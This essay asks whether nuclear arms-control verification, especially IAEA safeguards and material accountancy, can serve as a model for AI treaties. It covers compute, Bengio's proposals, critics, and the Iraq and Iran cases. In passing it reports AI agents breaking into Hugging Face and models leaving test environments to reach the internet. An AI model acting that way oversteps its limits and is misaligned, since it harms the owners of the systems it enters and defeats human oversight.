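# Can nuclear-style arms control treaties apply to AI? Countable inventories, compute and verification

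## What Bengio proposes and the objection to it

In nuclear arms control, states agree to limit their nuclear weapons or weapon tests and check that the other side complies. A number of scientists, company heads and officials want similar international agreements for artificial intelligence. One of the most prominent is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build trustworthy AI. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that treaties must be part of how the world governs AI.

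The standard objection is that no party could check whether the others were complying with an AI treaty. Inspectors could count the missiles, bombers and kilograms of plutonium covered by nuclear treaties, but an AI system is software, which anyone with a copy can copy again. The chips it runs on are the only ingredient an outsider might count, and their number doesn't show what the resulting system can do. If this objection is right, a state that feared cheating would have good reason not to sign.

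### Chips, compute and verification

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training makes or changes a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Both use AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's H100 that are built for the calculations of large AI models.

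A FLOP (short for floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers count training compute in FLOP. The word compute has two senses, which are easy to mix up: the quantity of calculation that chips have done, and the capacity of chips to do it. A training run has a quantity, so many FLOP. A data centre has a capacity, so many FLOP per second. Four factors give the quantity:

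compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most FLOP that one chip can do in a second, roughly 10¹⁵ for an H100 at the numerical precision common in training. Utilisation is the share of that peak which the chips reach in practice. It stays well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Take 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days. A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the sum is

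100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An inspector who counts the chips and identifies their type knows their number and peak speed, but not their utilisation or running time, which depend on what happened inside the building. If the same chips ran at 20% utilisation, the total would fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP; if half as many chips ran for twice as long, it would stay at 3.5 × 10²⁶. The inspector can work out a ceiling from the count alone, which is about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 100,000 H100s over 100 days. The formula also doesn't distinguish training from other uses, since chips that spend 100 days answering customers' questions perform FLOP too. This matters for any law or treaty that uses a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies.

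Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The judging deserves as much attention as the gathering. For example, someone has to decide whether a satellite photograph of a data centre is consistent with the number of chips the owner declared, and the owner may dispute that decision.

### Safeguards and arms control

People who invoke the nuclear precedent for AI often confuse two arrangements. The first is safeguards, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for missing nuclear material to check that a state is not diverting it from civilian use to weapons. Most of the states under safeguards have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) never to build nuclear weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

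Arms control verification takes place between rival states that already have the weapons. Each uses its own inspectors to check that the other keeps agreed limits on its weapons or weapon tests, as Washington and Moscow did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

For AI, the choice between these models affects who inspects whom and what states give up. Under the safeguards model, an international agency would inspect data centres in states that had agreed not to build certain systems in exchange for access to something they wanted. Under the arms control model, the United States and China would inspect each other while both kept building AI below an agreed limit. Each would also give up part of what it already has.

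Advocates of international control of AI often point to the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) recounts that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has held it up as a guide, and that Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an international agency on its scale. But the two superpowers limited their nuclear arsenals through treaties with each other, not through IAEA safeguards. An "IAEA for AI" would likewise not limit what the leading AI states may build unless they accepted the same inspections as everyone else.

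Bengio also draws on the licensing of nuclear power stations, in which an operator has to satisfy a national regulator that a plant is safe. This is domestic safety law, which needs no treaty or foreign inspectors.

### What Bengio has said

The phrase that ties Bengio most closely to nuclear treaties is a reporter's paraphrase. AFP reports him as saying that the world needs "guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls" in the first sentence of its interview of 15 September 2026, published by The Straits Times as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. His quoted words are milder. He called AI "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge", and said that the international community must govern it through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards".

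Bengio hedges his comparison of the two problems, and treaties are one of the remedies he lists. The "safeguards" on that list are democratic ones, unrelated to the IAEA's. He also told AFP that society needs time to put the necessary things in place and, according to AFP, stressed that all firms, especially American ones, must comply with future restrictions. The interview was prompted by a series of alarming events, including OpenAI's disclosure that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) had broken into the open-source platform Hugging Face in July.

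Eight days later, Bengio gave more detail in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, for instance by terrorists; the concentration of power; and loss of control of AI. He proposed a rule that would bar both companies and states from building any AI capable of large-scale harm. Developers would have to satisfy independent experts that both training and deploying a system are safe. They would monitor and report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Governments would license frontier AI, the most advanced systems, and require liability insurance. Technical solutions would make AI safe by design, "guaranteed by international agreements".

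The speech does not compare AI to nuclear weapons. Its only explicit nuclear reference is to nuclear energy, which Bengio lists with medicine and aviation as a technology that society already licenses. He does not mention treaties, compute, inspection or verification. Most of what he proposed to the Council is closer to how a national regulator treats a reactor operator or a drug maker than to the arms control plan that the AFP headline suggests.

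His other statements add little on verification, and the sources for some of them are weak. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, an interview published on 24 November 2026, gives his view of the pace of development in its headline and describes him as worried that society is not ready for what is coming. According to GZERO Media's *Yoshua Bengio* interview, he argued at a summit in Geneva earlier in 2026 that cooperation between the major AI powers will be critical as AI grows more capable.

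The only source for Bengio's position on compute is a secondhand report. Pravda.Ru's *Yoshua Bengio and LawZero Advocate for Regulating Compute to Slow AI Development* describes compute regulation as the main mechanism he identifies for slowing AI, because governments can influence the pace of development through the physical infrastructure that training requires. The report paraphrases Bengio rather than quoting him, so it is weak evidence that he wants a compute treaty. Even if the paraphrase is accurate, it concerns slowing development and does not explain how one state would check another.

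Bengio has himself raised the problem of compliance. In a talk for the organisation Concordia AI, available as an undated machine transcript from CEOInterviews (*Yoshua Bengio on AI arms race*), he warns of an arms race between countries and asks how anyone could make sure that they comply with any treaty. In another CEOInterviews machine transcript, which has at least one garbled sentence, an interviewer asks him whether mutual deterrence will work for AI as it did for missiles. He accepts that there are analogies but says that commercial incentives are a big difference. If the transcript is accurate on this point, Bengio agrees with one of his critics' main arguments.

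In these statements, Bengio specifies some parts of a scheme for checking AI. The developer bears the burden of proof, independent experts judge the proof before training and again before deployment, and incident reports provide information afterwards. He leaves open what quantity, if any, an agreement would limit, who would inspect a state as opposed to a company, whether inspectors would enter data centres, how anyone would find an undeclared project, and what would follow a breach. Other authors have drafted treaties that address such questions.

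Requiring developers to prove safety to independent experts works for those who come forward. A treaty between rivals must also deal with developers who don't, and Bengio offers no method for that in his statements. His rule also depends on what a system could do, so it would forbid a small, efficient system that could cause large-scale harm and allow a huge one that could not. This makes the rule harder to check from outside than a limit on chips, which is the critics' strongest objection.

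### The case against the nuclear model

In September 2026 Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who both work on nuclear policy, argued against the analogy in a Foreign Affairs essay, which the Azerbaijani site Minval republished in Russian. They grant that advanced AI, like nuclear technology, is powerful, hard to control and usable for good or ill, and that great powers are racing for it. But they argue that governments can track and account for nuclear material much more fully than the components of AI. States developed nuclear weapons and keep them under strict control, whereas AI comes mainly from private companies with strong commercial motives, which move faster than states can regulate. They add that nuclear technology has relatively few uses, while AI is entering nearly every branch of the economy and of security.

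Panda and LaRoche add a political difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Companies have disclosed that their models left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This alarmed Washington, but the incidents have done no large-scale damage so far. They doubt that such incidents alone can sustain the pressure that lasting oversight requires. Without enough political will, a treaty could fail even if verification were easy.

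The point about tracking is the one that bears on verification. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the essay, states that people can track and count the materials of a bomb, while they can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. If someone removes five kilograms of plutonium from a store, a careful enough measurement will show that it is missing. If someone copies a model's weights, the original file stays intact, so no inventory check at the laboratory will reveal the theft, and the thief can make a thousand more copies at almost no cost.

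The extreme case is open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that very little can then stop the model from spreading. It added that users can cheaply remove the model's built-in guardrails by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on dangerous data. Delivering nuclear weapons, the article noted by contrast, requires a missile or an aircraft, and export controls such as the Missile Technology Control Regime limit the trade in those.

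The AI Frontiers article, a guest commentary from June 2025, reaches a similar conclusion but gives three different reasons why the comparison between AI and nuclear technology fails. First, AI has far wider uses. Nuclear technology supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and its most important geopolitical application is the bomb. Second, AI is less excludable, meaning that it is harder to keep others from getting what they need for it. Third, the strategic value of AI is a matter of degree.

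That article's argument rests mainly on excludability. A nuclear chain reaction requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and few people can get either. AI has no equivalent ingredient. Compute comes closest, and the commentary concedes that the supply chain is currently narrow. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. But the commentary also cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, the likelihood that Chinese firms will eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms that get more performance out of the same hardware. If open models slightly behind the leaders are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and controlling the best chips does little to limit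 those uses.

This is a strong case against an export cartel, which is how the commentary describes the nuclear non-proliferation regime. A cartel works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Arms control between rivals has no such requirement. The Soviet Union could make its own missiles without American help, and the two countries still concluded missile treaties, because those treaties required each side to be able to check the other's missiles. An AI treaty would similarly depend on whether China and the United States could count and monitor each other's chips, and China making its own chips does not settle that question. Smuggling damages both schemes, since chips that cross a border in secret go undeclared.

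Treaty drafters face a separate problem if the value of AI is a matter of degree, because no natural line then divides harmless systems from decisive ones. According to the commentary, a state either has nuclear weapons or it does not, and even an old, crude one transforms its position. The commentary cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's enrichment sites as proof of how much that line matters. The benefit of AI, by contrast, rises with performance. Negotiators can still set a limit, as earlier negotiators did when they capped numbers of missiles, but it will be arbitrary, and the parties will have to move it as the technology improves. The commentary acknowledges that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might one day create a sharp threshold, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

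The commentary prefers to model AI governance on standards bodies and regulators such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Bengio's list of licensed technologies also begins with medicine and aviation. He and these critics of the nuclear analogy have similar views on how a government should treat its own AI companies, but they disagree about whether a dangerous capability calls for stronger measures between states.

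Panda and LaRoche also argue, in Minval's text of their essay, that much of the limited spread of nuclear weapons had causes other than treaties and inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy foresaw 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. South Korea and Taiwan dropped early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees and market access. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. Cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and democratic change deterred Argentina and Brazil. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough and got it. Panda and LaRoche are as sceptical of crediting treaties and inspections with the absence of nuclear war, and recall that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 a Soviet submarine came close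 to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

The history supports two conclusions about AI. If pressure, price and the force of allies did much of the restraining, then careful counting did less than the standard reply to Bengio assumes, and the lack of anything to count in AI would matter less. Panda and LaRoche draw the gloomier conclusion that AI has a harder problem and a weaker model to follow. Both readings fit the cases they cite. The essay's list does show that verification alone doesn't explain what became of the nuclear order.

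Other critics are less concerned with the analogy than with whether China would comply. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, published a paper arguing that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. On this view, the rule of law would make American companies more or less obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its members did not. The paper cites Germany after the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control as precedents. Its claim about Chinese intentions is an assertion, and a sceptic in Beijing could make the same claim about Washington. But the argument does show why verification matters so much in this debate. A government that trusted its rival to comply could sign without inspectors, but hardly any government in this rivalry has that trust.

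Doubts of this kind have become common among nuclear specialists. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, complained that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode that followed their essay, argued that domestic AI governance is harder and more urgent than international frameworks and should come first. Bengio would pursue both at once. His licences and safety proofs are domestic measures, but he told the Security Council that no member could contain the threat alone, and a country that licensed only its own developers would remain exposed to developers in other countries.

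### How researchers use the analogy

The academic literature is less divided into supporters and opponents of the comparison. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions for lessons on governing AI. She sorted them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Each work had to engage with an actual nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI. The review is a good guide to how scholars use the analogy, but it is a poor measure of how many experts reject it, because these criteria favour authors who expect the nuclear record to teach them something.

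Few analysts favor copying a nuclear institution wholesale. Hatz reports that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI", the most frequent institutional suggestion, stress its limits: the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software that spreads and changes quickly, the role of private companies, and the lack of agreement about the risks. Her main finding is that authors use the nuclear analogy for purposes that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be alike.

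Some authors borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and co-authors, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither superpower would attack because both would perish, into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state deters a rival's bid for AI dominance by being able to sabotage it. Others look for warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. One study in the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance, and that rivals will see AI proposals that lock in one nation's lead the same way. Still others value the failed plans because serious people proposed them. They reason that if Niels Bohr could urge international control of atomic energy on Churchill and Roosevelt, an international monopoly over AI chips can at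 least be discussed.

Verification is a dominant theme in those of the 43 works that deal with institutions and agreements. Several authors find AI hard to verify for the reasons that Panda and LaRoche give, and others add that its inner workings are opaque and that the same system can serve civilian and military ends. The debate now centres on chips because researchers saw little hope of monitoring software directly and looked for a physical input to control, as the nuclear regime controls fissile material. In a 2024 study that Hatz summarises, Sastry and colleagues argued that computing hardware gives governments a means of control that data and algorithms do not, because hardware is tangible and its supply chain is concentrated.

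In the same study, Sastry and colleagues describe limits to the comparison between compute and uranium. Chips emit no radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to detect. Releasing trained weights also has no direct nuclear parallel. Once the weights are out, it is too late to restrict them by controlling the chips that produced them. They therefore borrow the idea of controlling an input without claiming that chips behave like uranium.

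The review also cites Baker, who is less pessimistic. He studied the successes and failures of nuclear arms control verification in 2023 and concluded that the difficulties for AI might be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. For that to happen, negotiators would have to concentrate on aspects that inspectors can verify, such as chips, and somebody would have to develop the technical methods and institutions in advance. Hickey drew a related lesson from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, that verification becomes easier when engineers make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart. Neither shows that an AI treaty is verifiable today, but the people who have looked most closely at the nuclear record do not all agree with the critics. Hatz found that where formal verification is out of reach, some of them recommend norms and transparency measures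 instead.

### The argument in numbered steps

The critics do not write their objection out as a proof. Panda and LaRoche, for instance, say that AI is much harder to track than nuclear material. The standard reply to Bengio depends on the stronger claim that nobody can track it, and has the following form.

1. Nuclear treaties were verifiable because they limited things that inspectors could count. The picture fits safeguards on plutonium and uranium best. It is less obvious for a ban on weapon tests, which limits an event and leaves no stock to count.

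2. Compute is the only input to AI that outsiders can measure. Data, algorithms and weights are information, and people can copy them without trace. Chips are physical objects that come from a few factories. The word "only" carries the premise, and a single other observable sign of dangerous AI work would weaken it.

3. Compute does not show what a system can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of FLOP, and a count of chips does not reveal whether their owner used them for training or for inference.

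4. So no one can verify treaties of the nuclear kind for AI. This follows if the treaty limits what AI systems can do, as Bengio's rule against systems capable of large-scale harm would. Suppose instead that it limited chips or training compute directly. The parties could then verify it as far as they could find the chips and establish how their owners used them, and premise 3 would become a doubt about whether such a limit was worth having.

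## How nuclear safeguards account for material

Inspectors who safeguard civilian nuclear material often have to estimate plutonium rather than count it, and at the largest plants their margin of error amounts to enough plutonium for many bombs. The critics' first premise, that inspectors could count what nuclear treaties limited, is therefore only partly true even for these safeguards.

The basic method of nuclear safeguards is material accountancy, which, like a financial audit, checks the recorded stocks and flows of nuclear material against what people measure at the plant. The rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model text known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons sign agreements based on it. The stated aim is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities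 of nuclear material" from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes, and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. The model text gives no figures for "significant" or "timely", so the IAEA had to set them.

### Significant quantities and detection goals

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one bomb. It includes an allowance for material lost in processing and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

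Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a uranium bomb. Enrichment raises that share, typically to about 4% for power stations. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as high enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel while the reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant chemically extracts it from the spent fuel.

The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

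| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Unirradiated high enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
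| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state already has every workshop it needs, has practised with substitute materials and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The detection goals roughly match these times, so that the IAEA has some chance of raising an alarm before the state has a weapon. The IAEA could relax the goals for a state in which it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines detection time more loosely, without fixed periods, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a bomb.

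### From declaration to conclusion

A state's first declaration is the basis for all its later accounts. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect, the state sends the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material the agreement covers. It also describes each facility, including the layout and the form, location and flow of the material, and inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the description.

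The IAEA then uses the design information to draw the boundaries of material balance areas. People must be able to measure every transfer into or out of each area and determine how much material is inside when necessary. A state can ask for a separate area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

The plant's operator does most of the measuring. Staff weigh containers, work out the volume of liquid in tanks and take samples. Laboratory analysis (destructive analysis) is precise but uses up some of the sample. Instruments that measure the material's radiation from outside (non-destructive assay) are quicker and usually less precise. The operator records each change in the inventory, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA every month. The operator also takes a periodic physical inventory of everything in the area, usually once a year at large plants.

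Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between measurements. An intact seal shows that a container has not been opened, so inspectors do not need to measure its contents again. Cameras can record the movement of spent fuel out of a storage pool. Under the model agreement, these tools complement accountancy. In a reprocessing plant, they cannot cover all the pipes, valves, pumps and tanks.

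Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, check the instruments and take their own measurements. They also have to consider how a state could cheat, such as by replacing fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another plant for the length of a visit.

Testing every container would take too long, so inspectors test a random sample. Suppose a store holds 200 drums, ten of which are dummies, and the test always detects a dummy. Testing about 40 drums then gives a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 90% as the figure for a high detection probability. If only one drum were a dummy, inspectors would have to test 180 of the 200 for the same chance of finding it.

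At the end of the process, the IAEA states how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period, and how accurate that figure is. If there are serious doubts, its Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides how to respond. Under the model agreement, the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has been diverted, even without proof that any has.

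### The balance equation

The figure at the centre of this judgement comes from a short sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg, its books imply a closing stock of 400 kg. If the operator measures only 370 kg, the plant has 30 kg of material unaccounted for. The operator can't tell from this figure alone whether the missing plutonium is powder stuck to the equipment, whether it never arrived because someone overestimated the plutonium in the incoming fuel, or whether someone stole it.

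The meaning of the gap depends on the form of the material. Some areas hold only separate items, such as complete fuel assemblies, which inspectors can identify and count. The gap there should be zero, and the IAEA investigates if it isn't. Other areas hold material in bulk, as liquids, powders or gases, which must be measured. Each measurement is slightly wrong, so the IAEA expects a gap. The gap can even be negative, so that the plant appears to have gained plutonium. AI chips are separate items, so a count of them would not suffer from this kind of measurement error.

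A state that wanted to divert nuclear material from a bulk plant could falsify its records so that the books balanced. Inspectors guard against this by taking their own measurements. The state could also keep accurate records and take so little that the loss fell within the expected measurement error. More precise measurement is accountancy's only defence against this second method.

### A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms

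Precision is hardest to achieve at large reprocessing plants. The Rokkasho plant in Japan was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of that is plutonium, so roughly 8,000 kg would pass through the plant each year. The IAEA's standard for the error in closing a plutonium balance at such a plant is also 1%, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) quotes this calculation, which Shirley Johnson, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, made in 2009.

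An error of 80 kg doesn't mean that inspectors would notice any loss above 80 kg. Treat the 80 kg as one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely errors scatter, and assume that the errors follow a bell curve. If nobody has taken anything, the gap will still exceed 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time by chance alone. An IAEA that accepts false alarms in 5% of cases therefore sets its alarm at

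1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 132 kg.

A thief who took exactly 132 kg would set off this alarm only half the time, since the error is as likely to shrink the apparent gap as to widen it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

That is enough for about 33 bombs. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a similar figure, 246 kg, in a 1990 study that Lyman (2005) revisited in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* On the same assumptions, the theft of a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%, so accountancy alone would do almost nothing to deter a state that wanted one bomb's worth of material from such a plant.

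Better instruments would help, but the error would have to fall to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the annual flow, before inspectors could detect an 8 kg loss with the same confidence. The alternative is to take inventories more often, so that less plutonium passes through the plant between them. At an error of 1%, the flow between two inventories could be no more than about 240 kg, which Rokkasho would process in 11 days if it ran all year. Miller likewise calculated that weekly inventories would be enough. But a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave little time for reprocessing.

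Engineers have tried to get around this problem with near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments estimate the plutonium inside the equipment while the plant keeps running. The benefit depends on how accurate those estimates are. According to Kuperman and colleagues, one such system at Rokkasho had a total uncertainty of 6%.

A small plant is much easier to check. The older reprocessing plant at Tokai, also in Japan, separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, according to CNIC's *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium stocks. One per cent of that is 2.6 kg, and 3.29 times 2.6 kg is 8.5 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity. In theory, ordinary annual accountancy could nearly meet the IAEA's goal for quantity at Tokai, but not its goal of detection within a month.

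The plant's actual record was worse. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than should have arrived in spent fuel since 1977, a shortfall of nearly 3% of the plutonium it was thought to have processed. A few months later the government attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay. The remaining 59 kg was still more than seven significant quantities. Lyman doubts that anyone could have derived such exact figures, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

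Another plant at Tokai, which made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium, had accumulated a gap of about 69 kg by 1994. Plutonium powder had stuck inside the sealed boxes in which staff handled it. The operator and a US laboratory had built a system to measure this residue in place, but the overall uncertainty was about 15%. Even if the system measured 69 kg of residue, the IAEA could not exclude, with 95% confidence, that someone had diverted at least one significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator refused until a Washington advocacy group made the dispute public, then spent $100 million recovering the plutonium and replacing equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg.

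In 2005 the operator of the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in Britain, found that a broken feed pipe had been leaking into the building for months. The spilled solution contained about 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's material accounts gave the first warning, before any safety detector, but only after eight months. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, worked to the same one-month standard as the IAEA and had also missed the leak. In 2001 the operator and Euratom had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as fully operational.

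Kuperman and colleagues conclude that safeguards at such plants cannot come close to meeting their goal, even in a country as cooperative as Japan. They report that the IAEA once responded by adopting a weaker target based on what its instruments could detect. Defenders of the system answer that nobody relies on the accounts alone. CNIC notes that the Japanese government points to seals and surveillance, and Johnson argued that random short-notice inspections could add assurance. The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only the accounts, and a thief at Rokkasho would also have to get the plutonium past cameras and inspectors.

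No one showed that a state had diverted plutonium in any of these cases. Japan's neighbours could accept a large margin of error because Japan cooperated and few people suspected it of building a bomb. Members of the team that designed the Rokkasho safeguards, quoted by Lyman, said "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator was the most important factor in the safeguards' success. Lyman infers that even the best system would probably fail if that relationship were hostile. This is the most worrying part of the record for any treaty between rivals, including one on AI.

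### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

These calculations cover only material that a state has declared. If a state produces uranium or plutonium in secret, the material never enters the books, so the accounts cannot show it as missing. According to the lecture slides *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, traditional safeguards were designed to detect only one of several paths to the bomb, diversion from a declared facility.

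Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on its declared material, but in 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Israel's air strike on an Iraqi reactor ten years earlier had not ended Iraq's efforts. Regular inspections of the declared sites had not exposed the secret programme, and better measurements at those sites would not have exposed it either.

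The IAEA's legal authority had always been wider than its practice. INFCIRC/153 covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, and allows special inspections at additional locations if the state's information is inadequate. But routine inspections covered only what states had declared. The reporting deadlines also made it easier to hide a new plant. Until 1992, a government could wait until 180 days before nuclear material entered a plant to send preliminary design information, and by then the plant could be nearly finished. The Board of Governors then changed the rule to require governments to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it.

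In 1993 the IAEA began a broader reform, Programme 93+2, to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures fitted within existing agreements, but others needed legal powers that states had not yet granted. For these, the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) on 15 May 1997. A state that accepts it must provide more information about its nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) found that the most significant changes in the safeguards system came after 1991 and altered the philosophy of verification as well as the inspectors' daily work.

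With the protocol in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. To do so, it must find no sign of diversion from declared stocks and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Inspectors cannot reach this conclusion just by comparing measurements with records, because undeclared material does not appear in the records. They have to evaluate all the relevant information they have about the state, so the result is closer to an intelligence assessment than to an audit.

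The protocol is voluntary. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force that year, and 137 of them had also accepted the protocol. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for only 75 states, and for another 61 its conclusion covered only declared material. Lyman reports that the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that the protocol would not ensure the discovery of every undeclared activity, even where it applies.

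Critics also dislike one of its side effects, which is that the IAEA may reduce its checks at some declared plants once it has drawn the broader conclusion for a state. The reasoning is that diverted material would need further processing at a secret plant, which inspectors would find. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that inspectors could find every such plant, and point out that a state might send the material abroad.

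### Iran after June 2025

In Iran, inspectors lost track of material they had previously verified. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily. On 13 June Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined, and afterwards Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The agency estimates that when the bombing began, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has likewise said that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it if it chose to.

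Inspectors call what happened next a loss of continuity of knowledge. Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* explains that this means monitoring has stopped for so long that inspectors can no longer verify the movement, storage or condition of the material. The IAEA has an estimate of the opening stock in the balance equation but cannot establish the additions, removals or closing stock.

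Attempts to restore access have mostly failed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister reached an agreement in Cairo that let inspectors into undamaged sites. Later that month UN sanctions came back into force, and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report from November 2025, says that Iran owed the IAEA a special report on the location and status of its nuclear material after the attacks. Iran replied that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

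In September 2026, inspectors were able to visit the Bushehr power station. The same month the Board of Governors referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The latest IAEA report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, found no improvement. Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The bombing had begun 17 months earlier, and the agency's goal is to detect diversion of fresh high enriched uranium within one month. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the whereabouts of a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are unknown. Grossi has proposed gradual steps towards a return of inspectors. Iran argues that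 it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, but the IAEA maintains that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement.

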